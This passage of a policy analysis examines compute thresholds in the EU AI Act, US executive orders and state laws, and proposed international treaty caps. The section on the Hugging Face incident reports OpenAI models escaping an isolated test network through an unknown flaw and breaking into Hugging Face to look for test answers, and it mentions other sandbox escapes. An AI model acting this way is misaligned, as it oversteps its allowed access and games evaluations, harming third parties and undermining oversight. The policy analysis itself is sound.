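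Heim and Koessler also consider compute hard to game. A company that trains with less compute to avoid the rules will generally get a weaker model, which poses less risk. Better algorithms weaken this protection, but they regard algorithmic progress as gradual enough for regulators to keep up by updating the threshold.

Heim and Koessler do not think that updates should always move the threshold in the same direction. Besides the opposing pressures from better algorithms and a growing number of covered companies, they say regulators should consider how many people want to misuse AI, and should raise the threshold if the models it covers turn out to pose little risk. As compute becomes a worse guide to risk, they would combine it with other measures, such as capability tests or the number of users.

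Heim and Koessler's argument is stronger for models above the threshold, and Hooker's is stronger for models below it. A company that has spent more than 10^25 FLOP on a model has usually built something worth examining, and if it hasn't, it can tell the Commission so. But Kimi K2.5 would have gone unexamined because it fell below the threshold, although it was about as capable as models above it, so low training compute is no longer good evidence that a model is harmless.

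### A threshold that has not moved

Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as possible reasons. The Commission does this through a delegated act, a shorter procedure than passing a new law, although the European Parliament and the member states' governments can object.

France and Germany wanted the threshold raised to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*. Experts including the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission planned to brief governments on the subject in September 2025. An internal note from February 2026 listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission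 sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to a change, although tens of models were about to cross the threshold.

The EU amended the AI Act in 2026, mainly to deal with delays in putting it into practice, as the European Parliament's regularly updated briefing *AI Act* (2025) explains. But the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission does not appear to have changed it or published the outcome of a formal review by early December.

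Enforcement began on 2 August 2026 with the original threshold. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so it is too early to judge the rules' effect on safety.

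Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would roughly halve the median forecast for the number of models covered in 2028, but it would also exclude GPT-5, the highest-scoring of the six models in the previous section's table that came out between February 2025 and January 2026. The current threshold covers three of those six, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Grok 4 and GPT-5. The higher threshold would cover only Grok 4, since Epoch AI puts GPT-5 at 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

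Lowering the threshold to 3 × 10^24 FLOP would cover all six. Going by the pattern in Kumar and Manning's data, this would add about eight notable models a year, and probably more, since their database misses many smaller models. But if the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, the benefit would last only about six months.

Keeping the threshold unchanged has therefore done less harm than critics suggest. It still covers many of the largest developers' models, and a higher threshold would exclude some of the most capable. The greater weakness is that models below the threshold are covered only if the Commission designates them case by case. The internal note from February 2026 listed the criteria for systemic risk among the items to postpone. Clear criteria and quick designation would do more to bring in models like Kimi K2.5 than any new threshold would.

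## The American threshold of 10^26 operations

American rules use a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, ten times the European one. The threshold is a definition, not a presumption, so a model just below it is not covered, no matter how capable it is. The number began in 2023 as a stopgap in an executive order. By late 2026 it was part of state law, and Anthropic revealed that most of the models it had released that year fell below it.

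### From a stopgap to state law

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, required companies of any size to tell the federal government when they trained, or planned to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. They also had to report the results of their safety tests and how they protected the model's parameters from theft. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. Owners of computing clusters had to report any that could perform more than 10^20 operations per second, fast enough to complete a run of 10^26 in under 12 days at full speed.

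These numbers were to apply only until the Secretary of Commerce defined better technical criteria, which the secretary then had to keep up to date. In 2023 the threshold was nearly five times Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute, and in April 2025 Kumar and Manning still counted only two publicly available models above it. President Trump had already revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the Commerce Department had replaced the number.

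Other rules kept the 10^26 threshold. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, traces the high compute thresholds in later American bills to Biden's order. One of those bills, California's SB 1047, passed the state legislature in August 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety plan and ensure it could shut the model down. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. Outside auditors would have checked developers' compliance every year, and companies that rent out computing power would also have had duties under the bill.

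The cost condition would have narrowed the bill's coverage over time. At DeepSeek's reported cost per operation for V3, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $170 million. Once computing became 1.7 times cheaper, the same run would have cost less than $100 million and the bill would no longer have covered it. That is reasonable for a filter aimed at the richest developers, but it undermines one meant to track a dangerous capability.

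SB 1047 would have let a state agency change the compute threshold by regulation from 2027. The California Legislature's summary of the bill says that a board would have had to approve such regulations. Earlier versions also covered models about as capable as one at the threshold, according to Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*. That amounts to a threshold in effective compute, which would have kept pace with better training methods, but a developer cannot know for certain before training whether its model will qualify.

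Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* quotes his veto message, in which he argued that a law focused on the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security". He also questioned whether a threshold should depend on computation and cost when regulators could evaluate a system's actual risks.

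Transformer, a news site on AI policy, replied that evaluating every new model would ruin startups, because good tests for dangerous capabilities are slow and expensive. Like Heim and Koessler, it favoured compute as a first filter. Its evidence was that the leading language models had always been the ones trained with the most compute. That was largely true in 2024, but Anthropic's later disclosure makes it doubtful for 2026.

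### SB 53 and the laws modelled on it

Newsom signed SB 53, a milder bill than SB 1047, in September 2025. SB 53 kept the 10^26 threshold despite his objections to the earlier bill. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 and has two levels of duties.

The lower level applies to any developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The developer must publish basic information about any such model it releases and protect employees who report dangers. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

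Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and send the state confidential summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

The revenue condition matters only for companies that also cross the compute threshold. A company that earns $10 billion a year but has never trained a model above 10^26 operations has no duties under SB 53.

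Lawmakers narrowed the bill before passing it. According to a California Assembly committee analysis from September 2025, they dropped independent audits and raised the revenue cutoff, which had been $100 million. An earlier draft would have let the Attorney General update the definition of a large developer to keep up with the technology. Under the final law, the state's Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions each year, and the legislature must amend the law to adopt them.

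The number therefore became harder to change each time lawmakers reused it. Under Biden's order a cabinet secretary could have replaced it at any time, under SB 1047 an agency could have done so with a board's approval, and under SB 53 changing it takes a new law.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, also with a threshold of 10^26 operations, combined with a training cost above $100 million. Unlike SB 53, the bill also covered a model distilled from one above the threshold if training the copy cost more than $5 million. This partly closed the gap created by not counting the teacher model's compute. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments to bring it closer to SB 53. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

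Illinois has since enacted a similar law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that all three states rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. The laws are filters, since none forbids training or releasing a model because of its size.

### The Hugging Face incident and California's response

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with the usual safety filters switched off. The models were supposed to stay inside an isolated network. They found a previously unknown flaw in the one service connecting that network to the outside, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available AI models and data. OpenAI said the models had reasoned that the test answers might be stored there. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI had not yet released.

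SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report any of this to the state. As KQED explains, the law counts an event as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone or causes catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running. Both limits apply regardless of how much compute the developer used to train the model.

In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules. Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that the order brought back parts of SB 1047, including the ability to shut a model down. The order also convened four outside experts to advise on changes to state law. The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November.

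The main recommendation in the governor's summary, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), is that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies. Independent testers would check models during training and development as well as at release. The state would receive reports of more kinds of incidents, could order an emergency shutdown, and could limit the use of AI to design its successors. The summary links these proposals to dozens of recent cases in which models escaped from test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside systems.

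The Hugging Face case exposed a gap that wider incident reporting would address more directly than a lower compute threshold would. Standards for all companies would also make the threshold matter less. The threshold would remain, though, because testing every small model independently would bring back the burden that Transformer warned about, and the state would still need some way to decide which models deserve the closest attention.

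### What Anthropic disclosed

AI companies usually keep their training compute secret. On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who worked on the 2020 scaling-law study, said that outsiders had overestimated how much computation the company needed. He said that most of the Claude models it had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP, some considerably less, and that these included models that had advanced the frontier. The Chinese technology site IT之家 summarises the statement in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). On the same day, Jared Kaplan published the company's pretraining loss data in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026).

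McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms. He expected progress to speed up as AI takes over more of the research, even if training runs hardly grow. He therefore thought regulators should also consider what models can do and how much AI accelerates research.

He did not name the models below the threshold or give a figure for any of them. Since he said only "most", Anthropic's largest models could still be above it. In *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, commenter Vladimir Nesov guesses that the Mythos and Fable models used more than 10^26 FLOP, and that Opus 5.5 probably did too. He thinks several earlier Opus models used less.

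Nesov had previously estimated that Anthropic trained the Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. That estimate assumed 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens for each, or 78 trillion tokens in total:

6 × (650 × 10^9) × (78 × 10^12) ≈ 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP.

After the disclosure he lowered his guess to 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens for each, or 27 trillion tokens:

6 × (450 × 10^9) × (27 × 10^12) ≈ 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

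The new figure fits McCandlish's statement, but so would many others. Nesov works backwards from Anthropic's prices, its likely profit margins and how efficiently its chips run, and he has to guess the last two. He is a careful outsider, yet his earlier estimate was wrong by a factor of about four, so a regulator without access to a company's records could easily place a model on the wrong side of the threshold.

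The totals in the disclosure include reinforcement learning and other later stages of training, according to the same discussion, and SB 53 counts those stages too. So a model that McCandlish placed below 10^26 is probably not a frontier model under California law. Anthropic would still have duties under SB 53 if Nesov is right about Mythos and Fable, since one model above the threshold is enough to make it a frontier developer. But SB 53 would not require it to publish information about new models below the threshold or report incidents involving them.

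Distillation may explain part of the low figures. Nesov suggests that Opus 4.8 may have learned from the larger Mythos model. SB 53's definition does not mention compute used to train a teacher model, so it may leave the same gap as the European rules.

Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5 was already below 10^26 FLOP too. McCandlish's statement is better evidence because it comes from a company that knows its own totals, and because he made it while acknowledging that releasing the information hurt Anthropic competitively. But it concerns only one company, which believes that it trains more efficiently than its rivals.

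McCandlish also said that relying on the 10^26 threshold had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. That could be true if OpenAI's models were below the threshold. But lowering the threshold alone would not have made the incident reportable, because SB 53 requires serious harm and has an exception for safety evaluations, and these would still have excluded it.

### The dispute over 10^25

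Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, but in June 2026 it proposed a lower number for federal law. Its Advanced AI Framework (Anthropic, 2026) would regulate developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI R&D. The framework would let the government block dangerous models and impose fines tied to a company's worldwide revenue, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Anthropic added that a threshold based on capabilities might make sense later, as the compute needed for dangerous models falls.

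The company then turned these ideas into a draft bill and shared it with a few congressional offices. After the draft leaked in October, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, attacked its compute threshold. In a post carried by 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he wrote that some of the ideas might be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. On 30 November he added that the threshold of 10^25 was about a hundredth of the compute used for the leading models, which he put at 10^27. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he argued that large laboratories could absorb compliance costs more easily than smaller rivals.

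Sacks would have a strong case against a threshold that used compute alone, because many startups can afford a training run of 10^25 FLOP and the number of models above that level is growing quickly. But Anthropic's framework would exempt any company below both the revenue and the spending limits. If a final bill keeps those limits, a startup below them could train a model far above 10^25 FLOP without being covered. More companies will pass $500 million in AI revenue as the industry grows, so Sacks has a point when he says "eventually", but a company that large can afford to test its models.

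Sacks's figure of 10^27 also looks too high for many of the best models. Four days after his remarks, McCandlish disclosed that most of that year's Claude models were less than ten times above the proposed threshold of 10^25, if they exceeded it at all. Even 3 × 10^26 FLOP, the figure Nesov uses as an example for Fable 5, is only 30 times that threshold. McCandlish expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because its efficient training keeps more of its models between the two thresholds. He considered that reasonable.

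Critics who wanted stronger regulation were more concerned with the rest of the draft. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival proposal in Congress, and argued that it might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is under existing law. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court to block a model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, wanted the government to be able to stop a model first and argue in court afterwards.

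Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft put the June framework into legislative language and that the company would revise parts of it. He said the draft's risk threshold, meaning how serious a danger must be before the rules apply, came directly from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider it. This is a significant concession after the Hugging Face incident, because a federal law that copied California's definition of serious harm could miss similar incidents even if it lowered the compute threshold tenfold.

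### Regulating companies instead of models

Another option is to drop the compute threshold and regulate companies by their size or research spending. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), by Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan, proposes regulating companies that spend very large amounts on AI research and development, such as $1 billion a year. Research spending is easier to predict from year to year than the compute a dangerous model will need. Many risks also depend on how a company behaves, including how well it guards its models and how it uses them before release.

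The Hugging Face incident supports the last point. It happened during internal testing and involved an unreleased OpenAI model. If the duty to report had depended on company size, nobody would have needed to know how much compute went into each model.

In 2025, Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* had suggested a similar test, with possible cutoffs of around $100 million in annual revenue or around $1 billion in research or capital spending, and asked for periodic reviews. A draft ballot measure in California, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, lists company valuation, capital raised, research spending, revenue and the number of AI employees alongside a threshold of 10^26 operations that a commission could adjust.

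In their report for California, Bommasani and colleagues were more sceptical of company size. They considered such general measures a poor fit for AI and preferred to combine compute thresholds with other measures. A company can spend over $1 billion on self-driving cars or advertising systems without training a model that could help someone build a weapon. A small company can also build a powerful model using methods that others have published.

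The table compares three rules. A "large" developer here has more than $500 million in AI revenue and spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development, and a "smaller" one is below both limits. Each row assumes the developer has trained nothing bigger than the model shown.

| Largest model (FLOP) | Developer | SB 53 | Anthropic's framework | Research spending alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
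| 3 × 10^26 | Large | Full duties | Covered | Covered |
| 7 × 10^25 | Large | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| 4 × 10^24 | Large | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| 2 × 10^26 | Smaller | Lighter duties | Not covered | Not covered |
| 2 × 10^25 | Smaller | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

Anthropic's framework is stricter than SB 53 for large companies but looser for smaller ones, because it would place no duties on a small company with a very large model. This would matter if Congress replaced the states' rules. Cimino favours common federal standards for publishing test results and reporting incidents, and SB 53 now covers such a company in both areas.

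Research spending is the better trigger for a government mainly concerned with the first appearance of a dangerous capability. The companies that spend the most will usually get there first, and they remain covered when their training becomes more efficient. Adding a low compute minimum, perhaps 10^25 FLOP, would exempt companies that spend heavily on other kinds of AI. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) lists which companies to cover among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

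Neither a compute threshold nor a spending limit works well once a capability spreads. A capability that needs 7 × 10^25 FLOP today will need less than 10^25 in about ten months if the requirement drops tenfold a year, or in about 21 months if it drops threefold. Large developers will probably still be covered because they will have trained bigger models, but smaller developers that have caught up will fall below both limits.

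California's legislature wrote in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025) that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose a significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation. The Department of Technology's first recommendations on the law's definitions are due at the start of 2027. Unless legislators act on them, the 10^26 threshold, which Biden's order introduced as a temporary measure, will stay in force.

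## Treaty caps designed to be lowered

The European and American thresholds add duties for developers who cross them, but they don't stop anyone from training a larger model. Several proposals for an international treaty would forbid training runs above a set amount of compute. These proposals are meant to keep companies and governments from building AI that nobody could control. Under these proposals, the cap may have to fall as training methods improve. By contrast, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes 10^26 FLOP as a threshold for extra scrutiny that should rise so that it covers only a small number of frontier systems.

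The idea of a falling cap goes back at least to March 2023, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed one in TIME magazine. His article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), responded to an open letter that asked for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Yudkowsky thought six months was far too short and called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with a ceiling on training compute that governments would lower as algorithms became more efficient. He wanted no exceptions for governments or militaries, and he wanted states to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He did not suggest a starting number for the ceiling, or a rate or procedure for lowering it.

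### What the MIRI draft forbids

MIRI later proposed numerical limits and a procedure in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under this draft treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every cognitive task. The draft contains three compute thresholds and a limit on unmonitored groups of chips.

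| Limit | Level | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Strict Threshold | 10^24 FLOP | No training run may exceed it |
| Strict Post-training Threshold | 10^23 FLOP | No further training of an existing model may exceed it |
| Monitored Threshold | 10^22 FLOP | Larger runs need approval and monitoring |
| Covered chip cluster | Computing power of 16 H100 chips | Larger clusters must be in declared, monitored facilities |

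Before starting a run above 10^22 FLOP, a developer would have to report it and give the coalition's staff access to the training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be at the site and approve the run in writing. The developer could use only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. The coalition could exempt activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, even above the ceiling.

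The lower limit on post-training is meant to cover models that already exist. In mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. Many have open weights, so governments can't stop people from using them, but they might prevent large modifications. Based on chip time, an estimate for turning V3's base model into R1 is at most about 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP, so a similar project could fall on either side of the limit. A developer who fine-tuned a small model on R1's answers, as DeepSeek did, would not even have to report it.

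The draft also leaves unclear whether successive post-training runs on the same model count together. If they don't, ten runs of 10^23 FLOP could add as much compute as the ceiling allows for a new model.

Scher and colleagues set the ceiling slightly below the compute used for V3. They expected models trained with less than 10^24 FLOP to be safe under the methods of the time, and they wanted a buffer against better algorithms. That buffer is small relative to V3. If the compute needed to match V3 fell threefold each year after its release in December 2024, 10^24 FLOP could be enough by early 2026. If it fell tenfold each year, 10^24 FLOP could be enough by mid-2025, before MIRI published the draft. The buffer against a dangerous model is presumably larger, but nobody knows how much compute such a model would take.

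### Who may lower the ceiling

Under the draft, a Coalition Technical Body would test models trained with compute between the monitored threshold and the ceiling, to measure how much capability a given amount of compute now produces. Its head, the Director-General, could then propose new thresholds. If waiting posed a security risk, the Director-General could change a threshold immediately, but only for thirty days. Keeping the change longer would require approval from the Executive Council, whose only initial members, the United States and China, would each have a veto.

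Thirty days is enough to handle ordinary progress. Even if the compute requirement falls tenfold a year, it drops by only about 17% in a month. A deadlock between the two governments would do more harm because the ceiling would return to its old value, which after a year would be three to ten times too high. Scher and colleagues regard the consensus rule as protection against pressure to relax the thresholds, but it can also keep an outdated ceiling in place.

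Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a "Compute Pause Button" that would stop training above a threshold through controls built into chips, a system for tracking the chips, and laws. They expect any fixed threshold to become outdated and suggest that a panel of experts meet regularly to revise it. The panel would use a broad set of capability tests and adjust the threshold when a model reached a given score with less compute than any earlier model.

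Al Ramiah and colleagues would not use the tests as the main trigger for a pause, because tests can miss unknown dangers. They also want a substantial safety margin because the tests are imprecise. They leave open which tests the panel should use. They want regulators to act quickly, and point to the European Commission's power to update its threshold without a new law. But the Commission appears never to have used that power, so an easy procedure does not guarantee that regulators will use it.

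### Aguirre's higher caps

The physicist Anthony Aguirre would start with a ceiling a thousand times higher than MIRI's. In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human*, he proposes limiting the total compute that goes into any output of an AI model to 10^27 FLOP, and the speed at which a system may run to 10^20 FLOP per second. At that speed, 10^27 operations take about 116 days.

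Aguirre's *Appendixes* include in the total the compute used to answer a question, as well as the training of any teacher model, which the European rules leave out. To put the caps in place, the United States would first ask companies to pause any run that might exceed 10^27 FLOP. It would then negotiate an agreement with China and other countries that make advanced chips.

These caps are hard limits, but an international agency could lower them to compensate for better algorithms, or raise them if developers could guarantee that their systems were safe. Aguirre sets no timetable for lowering them, but he accepts that lower limits may become necessary, and that compute may eventually matter so little that governments need rules based on risk or capability. He cites a study in which the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 a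 year. If the same held for the most capable AI systems, he writes, a compute limit would not stay useful for very long.

The thousandfold difference between the two ceilings equals about six years of progress if the requirement falls threefold a year, or three years if it falls tenfold. Aguirre's cap would also have allowed most recent models. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than a tenth of the compute it permits. He mainly wants the cap to prevent runaway development of superintelligence. He thinks only a quite low cap would prevent weaker systems that could still disrupt society, so he would control those through legal liability and licensing.

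### Schedules, indexes and expert bodies

A treaty could set out the reductions in advance, for example by cutting the cap to a third of its previous value every January. The lower number would then take effect automatically, and a single government could not block it. The risk is that the negotiators choose the wrong rate. If the cap falls by a factor h each year while efficiency rises by a factor g, the effective compute of the largest legal run changes after t years by a factor of

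(g / h)^t.

With h = 3 and g = 10, the cap is about 410 times too high after five years. If the two rates are reversed, the cap is too low by the same factor, and the treaty forbids much harmless work.

Starting well below the dangerous level helps, but only for a while. If the cap starts a factor M below that level and falls too slowly, the margin lasts

log M / log (g / h) years.

With h = 3 and g = 10, a tenfold margin lasts just under two years, compared with one year if the cap did not fall. A schedule also cannot be set in advance to account for a sudden invention. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, which is nearly two years of progress at g = 3.

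An index would tie the cap to measured efficiency. Regulators could choose a set of tests, record the least compute anyone had used to reach a certain score, and lower the cap in proportion to any fall in that record. If the record fell from 10^23 FLOP to 2 × 10^22, they would cut the cap to a fifth of its previous level. Governments would not have to predict g, but they would have to agree on how to measure it. Published estimates of g differ so widely that two governments with opposing interests could easily find credible indexes that produced different results.

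An index also lags behind progress, because regulators can record a gain only after testing a more efficient model that someone has already trained. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a delay of d years leaves the cap too high by a factor of g^d. For six months, that is about 1.7 at g = 3 and 3.2 at g = 10. The treaty could set the cap lower to allow for a known delay, but it could not correct for secrecy, since a laboratory that hid its best methods would keep the official cap high while getting more out of every legal run.

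Experts can respond to a sudden invention, disregard an odd test result, and correct a wrong estimate at their next meeting. But they may be biased in one direction, like the American panel that deliberately undercorrected its estimates of Soviet yields. AI experts who were equally afraid of missing a danger would lower a cap too far. If governments must approve each change, as in MIRI's draft, the experts may also be unable to act on a correct estimate.

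A treaty could combine these methods. The cap might fall threefold every year unless the United States and China agreed to stop it, and experts could lower it further in an emergency. If the two countries deadlocked, the cap would keep falling at the slow estimate of g, which is safer than leaving it unchanged. But both would have to give up their veto over the scheduled cuts before knowing how much they would lose from them.

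### How soon the ceiling reaches a single chip

The MIRI draft rates an H100 at 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At 40% utilisation, the chip performs about 4 × 10^14 operations per second and would take about 80 years to complete a run of 10^24 FLOP. The table assumes that the ceiling falls at the same rate as the compute needed to reach a given capability. Each time in the table is how long one H100 would need to reach the ceiling, and so to train a model with the capability that once took 10^24 FLOP.

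| Years after the start | Ceiling at g = 3 (FLOP) | Time on one H100 | Ceiling at g = 10 (FLOP) | Time on one H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 80 years | 10^24 | 80 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 27 years | 10^23 | 8 years |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 9 years | 10^22 | 10 months |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 3 years | 10^21 | 1 month |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 1 year | 10^20 | 3 days |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^21 | 4 months | 10^19 | 7 hours |

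At first, the ceiling is easy to enforce because breaking it with a single chip would take 80 years. After five years at g = 3, or two years at g = 10, it would take less than a year.

The other limits in the draft would have to fall too. At g = 10, the ceiling would fall to the monitored threshold of 10^22 FLOP after two years, and at g = 3 after a little more than four. From then on, developers could legally exceed the capability the ceiling was meant to cap without reporting anything, unless the coalition lowered both numbers. Scher and colleagues note that the largest unmonitored cluster must also become three times smaller each year to give the same assurance if the requirement falls threefold. At that rate, a 16-chip limit would fall to a single chip in two and a half years, or in 14 months at g = 10.

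These times could be shorter. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation, which makes a chip about 2.5 times as fast as in the table. At that speed, 16 H100s reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^24 in two years. The draft counts an 8-bit operation as a full operation, so a developer who used the faster format would finish sooner but could not legally train a larger model.

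The last rows of the g = 10 columns are probably too pessimistic, because efficiency gains shrink in small runs. A single H100 also has only 80 gigabytes of memory, which makes it hard to train a large model on one chip.

But there is no known minimum for training compute near 10^24 FLOP. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that a human brain performs about that many operations in a lifetime of learning, and does not treat the brain as the physical limit of training efficiency. A brain operation may not be equivalent to one on a chip, but the estimate suggests that even human-level AI might eventually take less compute to train than MIRI's cap allows.

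### When limits on compute stop working

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett, who also worked on the MIRI draft, explains when such a treaty would fail. A training limit works only if dangerous models need large, monitored clusters and the models people can train below the limit are harmless. Better algorithms threaten both conditions. In a monitored data centre, governments can respond by lowering the limit. But if a small unmonitored cluster is enough to train a dangerous model, a lower limit won't stop anyone willing to break it. Barnett expects that if algorithms kept improving, control through compute would probably become infeasible at some point, for example if one consumer graphics card were enough to train a dangerous model.

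The difference between data-centre chips and consumer cards would not delay this for long. If a card trains models at a tenth of an H100's speed, each training time in the table would apply to the card about two years later at g = 3, or one year later at g = 10.

Developers might also link many permitted clusters over the internet. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering their maximum size or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. A lower size limit would make monitoring more intrusive, and a skilled group might disguise its traffic.

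Lowering the cap too late would be hard to correct. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but the finished model can run on a cluster of a few. If a company trains a dangerous model before the cap is lowered, governments would have to control the use of that model as well as the training of new ones, which would mean monitoring much smaller clusters.

Barnett considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, so most of his recommendations concern hardware. He recommends that governments find out where AI chips are and require new ones to report their location through tamper-resistant mechanisms. He also wants governments to encourage small buyers to rent computing power from large data centres instead of owning chips, keep chip manufacturing concentrated in a few countries, and develop ways to tell training apart from the ordinary use of a model. He thinks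 restraining AI for more than a few months would probably require some restrictions on research too.

The schedule gives a rough idea of how much time the hardware measures could buy. Halving the amount of compute that someone can gather unnoticed delays the point at which it suffices by

log 2 / log g years.

That is about seven and a half months at g = 3 and three and a half at g = 10. Reducing hidden clusters from 1,000 chips to 10 would add about four years at the slower rate and two at the faster one. These delays are useful, but they end unless efficiency stops improving.

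Barnett recommends acting early because nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, and nobody knows what a model will be able to do until someone trains it. He does not predict when control will become impossible. His general conclusion follows from the arithmetic as long as g stays above 1. The timing is much less certain because it depends on the rate for small runs, which researchers have measured least. At a factor of 1.3 a year, which Gundlach and colleagues' results imply for very small runs, another tenfold fall would take almost nine years.

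### Ordinary computing and ratification

At first, a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would affect few people. Scher and colleagues also chose a limit of sixteen H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, partly so that hobbyists would not cross it by accident. But a falling ceiling would eventually forbid ordinary work. According to Belfield, OpenAI used about 2 × 10^21 FLOP to train GPT-2, a 2019 language model that is weak by current standards. A student could no longer legally repeat that run after six years if the ceiling fell threefold a year, or within three years if it fell tenfold a year.

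The draft makes this worse by presuming that any unauthorised training above its limits is an attempt to create superintelligence. That is reasonable to suspect of a secret data centre, but not of a student with one chip. Exemptions for medicine and other uses would help some researchers, though those researchers would have to ask permission.

Supporters of compute caps accept much of this objection. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers and consider it morally undesirable to try. They expect even the 16-chip limit to be hard to enforce, since clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be difficult to find. Aguirre expects that as hardware gets faster, his caps will apply to smaller clusters and perhaps individual chips, and he predicts objections about privacy. MIRI's main answer is to restrict research so that the cap does not have to fall far. If that fails,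 the treaty must either intrude on ordinary computing or stop controlling the capability that governments created it to limit.

Governments may also refuse to ratify a cap that can change. In 1974, American and Soviet officials could compare the 150-kiloton limit with the weapons they planned to test, yet the treaty took more than sixteen years to enter into force. A government that ratified a falling cap would have to accept future limits without knowing which of its projects they would end. The limits would also affect countries unequally, because those with better methods would get stronger models from the same amount of permitted compute, and the others could no longer make up the difference with more chips.

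MIRI's draft gives the United States and China a veto over limits they oppose, but other countries would have a veto only if they joined the Executive Council. Otherwise they could recommend changes but would be bound by the Council's decisions. If France or Japan ratified the treaty without joining the Council, for example, it would have to accept whatever limits the United States and China later agreed on. A country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment.

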